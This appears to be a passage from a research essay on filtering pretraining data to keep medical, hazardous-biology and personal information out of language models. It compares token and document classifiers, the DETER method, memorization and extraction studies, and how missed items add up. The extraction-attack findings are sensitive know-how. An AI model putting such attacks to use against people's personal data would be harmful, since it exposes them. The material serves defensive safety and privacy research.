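The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.94 vs. 0.89), but it was the worse filter. The two scores measure different things. According to the researchers' labels, only half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical, so it removed a lot of harmless text. It also missed medical sentences in documents that were mostly about something else, and only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

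Detection scores did predict the outcome in a fairer comparison. Rathi and Radford set six token classifiers, with F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.89, to remove exactly 20% of the tokens each. Models trained on text filtered by the classifiers with higher F1 scores knew less medicine for a given loss of other knowledge.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's. Rathi and Radford's test documents came from the same collection as their training data, and all six classifiers judged the same units and removed the same amount of text. Chen and colleagues tested on synthetic answers but filtered real documents, and their two-stage filter may have removed less. A developer can probably trust a small difference in F1 only under conditions like Rathi and Radford's.

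Even a reliable F1 score doesn't measure how the model will behave when someone asks about the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the best token filter refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused other requests almost as often as health questions, although its classifier had the best F1.

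### Label errors and stricter thresholds

To see how much classifier errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the token classifier's decisions at random. If a classifier is right with probability *a* and each decision flips with probability *r*, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

The classifier was right 89% of the time, so flipping 5% of its decisions would raise the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Increases of this size made filtering much less effective. Further errors did progressively less damage because the filter was already poor.

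*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found a similar pattern in work on keeping unwanted traits such as sycophancy from spreading during fine-tuning. The method depends on sorting training examples by whether they show the trait. When the sorting missed 5% of the examples that did, the score for leakage of the trait rose from 22.4 to 29.7. At 25% it was 43.8, so the score rose more per miss over the first 5% than it did afterward. False positives changed the score comparatively little.

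Random flips are a simplification, because a real classifier that misses one page on a topic will probably miss similar pages too. A model might then learn that topic thoroughly but little of the rest of the subject, and an average score would not show this unevenness.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate with a stricter threshold. Rathi and Radford tried removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. A very strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can relearn the harmless subjects from what remains. Stricter filtering also made performance worse across the board, and with hazardous biology much of that loss would be in the neighbouring science.

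They also found that token classifiers can learn from coarse labels. When they gave every token its document's label, the filter was only slightly worse. This is encouraging for biology, where experts have mostly labelled whole papers.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. If the trend does reverse, the same filter, with the same recall, would be adequate for one generation of models but inadequate for the next.

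A classifier can also match its labels perfectly and still miss text that the developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford's classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at medicine. The two mostly overlap, though some text improves a skill without stating any of the relevant facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as unresolved the related question of whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has correctly approved.

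### Using the removed documents

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also tried to keep medical knowledge out of models, which had up to about 1 billion parameters. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of these documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

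To test how long the effect lasted, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, these were the amounts of text required:

| Method | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage is about twentyfold and grew with model size. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the original training text, and 0.10 million is about the length of a novel. Part of this quick recovery may come from learning the style of medical papers, which would lower prediction error without teaching the model much medicine.

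Token filtering also had a smaller advantage over document filtering here than in the earlier study. It required about twice as much retraining, compared with nearly nine times as much for Rathi and Radford's largest model. The studies used different model sizes and filtering rates, so the benefit of filtering tokens may depend heavily on these choices.

Classifier errors matter more with DETER. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model trains on it as usual and doesn't train against it. If the classifier wrongly flags a biology document, the model may lose it from its training data and then train against it as well.

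Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier, so they can't say how sensitive the method is to classification errors. The same classifier also chose some of the evaluation documents, so that part of the evaluation may miss the classifier's mistakes, although the team also used outside medical texts and exams. They do not claim that the results extend to truly hazardous abilities or to larger models.

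Later training can make a filtered model less safe even when nobody is trying to undo the filter. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators on safe pictures only, and the share of unsafe outputs rose for every model. It rose by 9.4 percentage points even for the model with no flagged training pictures and the safer text encoder. This probably happened because fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect for biology when they trained on unrelated text, perhaps because a model can't recover a missing fact by becoming more fluent.

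### What models remember after scrubbing

Privacy researchers can measure outcomes more directly, by trying to extract personal data from a trained model. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) did this with versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on human rights court cases. The researchers recovered 23% of the personal data in the training set from one model, and about 30% of the personal details the model produced were real. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, cut the 23% to 3%. It needs no detector, so its protection doesn't depend on recall.

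An item that appeared twice in the data leaked about twice as often. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied repetition with larger models by inserting invented biographies into the training data between 1 and 256 times. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

With just 16 copies of a biography in the smaller training set, attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded nearly every time if the attacker already knew most of the other details. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and the smaller model needed more copies. A model trained on the biographies only in the first quarter of its run had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them in the last quarter retained more than usual. An item the detector misses can therefore be harmless in one training run and easy to extract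 in another, even if the detector's recall is the same in both.

Scrubbing also affects what a model can do with personal data it is supposed to use. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran Presidio over medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. Presidio left nearly half of the mentions of places unmasked and masked some medication quantities as dates of birth.

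Training on the scrubbed conversations barely lowered the models' scores on general measures of text quality, but it taught them to write placeholders. When an answer required personal details that the user or a search tool had supplied, only 64.3% of the medical answers and 84.8% of the legal ones were free of placeholders, compared with 100% for models trained on the original text. In this case the detector both missed real data and damaged the model.

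### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Even a perfect detector might give less privacy than one would expect from its score. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures and tried to tell from each model which pictures had been used to train it. With one false alarm in 10,000, their attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures. Most of these belonged to a small group of unusual pictures, and the attack identified only 0.1% of the 45,000 least exposed ones.

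The team then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and trained new models on the remaining 45,000. The rate for these should have stayed at 0.1%, but it rose to 0.6%. Pictures that had been fairly ordinary next to the odd ones now stood out. In one case, removing ten well-chosen pictures raised the attack's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses from Enron's archive, each appearing once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted from the training data every address it output, and trained again from the same starting point. When they repeated the prompts, the new model output different addresses. It took four rounds before the prompts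 produced no more addresses.

Chance differences between training runs don't explain this, because when the team retrained the model five times on the unchanged data, those models always revealed fewer new addresses than the ones trained after a removal. The newly exposed addresses had been nearly extractable from the start.

Removal eventually worked, at least for those prompts. But deleting one person's data at their request may expose someone else's address that was previously safe. A developer would have to repeat its leak tests after each change to the data, and the detector's score would not show the new exposure.

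Adding data can have a similar effect. When Borkar and colleagues added more addresses to the training set, the model revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the original ones. Shared names seem to explain part of the problem. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. When the team removed later training text that contained the same names and trained again, only 10 of the 177 became extractable.

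No comparable result exists for biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also lists as an open problem whether filtering one subject can have large unintended effects on a model's abilities in another.

### The cost of a miss

If a filter misses a phone number, the worst likely result is that the model reveals it and one person gets unwanted calls. The total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of misses, so recall is a reasonable guide to how much harm the filter prevents.

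The effect of missing a biology document, by contrast, depends on what else is in the training data. A document that repeats a textbook adds almost nothing, because the model can learn the same material from text the filter is meant to keep, but another document might be the only source of some finding. Two filters with the same recall could therefore leave their models with very different knowledge if they miss different documents.

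Repetition makes the difference larger. Suppose a fact appears in several documents and the filter catches each one independently. The table uses some of the repetition counts from *Hubble*.

| Documents stating the fact | Expected misses at 95% recall | Chance of at least one miss | Expected misses at 99% recall | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 56% | 0.16 | 15% |
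| 64 | 3.2 | 96% | 0.64 | 47% |
| 256 | 12.8 | nearly 100% | 2.6 | 92% |

A detector with 95% recall will almost always miss at least one copy of a widely repeated fact. If the fact appears in 256 documents, the detector will miss nearly 13 of them on average, which is not far below the 16 copies that let Wei and colleagues extract biographies under favourable conditions. Raising recall to 99% would cut the expected misses by four fifths but increase the F1 score only slightly.

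The assumption that a detector's misses are independent fits reworded science better than repeated phone numbers. If 16 pages contain the same line with the same number, a detector will usually remove all the copies or none, so the chance that any survive stays near 5%. When 16 writers explain a finding in their own words, the filter has 16 separate chances to miss it. At equal recall, a repeated phone number is therefore more likely to be removed completely than a repeated scientific fact.

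### Linked records

As a rough rule, a missed personal detail harms one person, but missing one of the long lists of phone numbers that Subramani and colleagues found in C4 would expose everyone on the list.

Personal details also become more revealing in combination. Furukawa and Oprea tested how well an attacker could recover people's home cities from a model fine-tuned on unscrubbed medical conversations. When the attacker knew only a person's name, fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which the attacker's 50 best guesses included the right city from 11.1% to 15.7%. When the attacker also had a redacted copy of the conversation, which no longer contained the city, fine-tuning raised that share from 8.0% to 22.6%, a gain about three times as large. Wei and colleagues likewise found that attacks worked best when the attacker already knew most of a biography.

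The harm from missing a birth date or a city depends on what else an attacker can find, just as the harm from missing a biology document depends on what else the model can learn. A count of missed items gives equal weight to a city that completes someone's profile and a city that an attacker can't connect to anybody.

Many of the documents that a proxy filter for hazardous biology misses will add nothing dangerous to the model, so a miss often does less harm than a leaked phone number. Linked personal records mostly harm the people they describe, and researchers can estimate how many are at risk by attacking the model themselves. But the rare hazardous document that gets through could harm people who appear nowhere in the training data, and researchers have no safe experiment for estimating how many.
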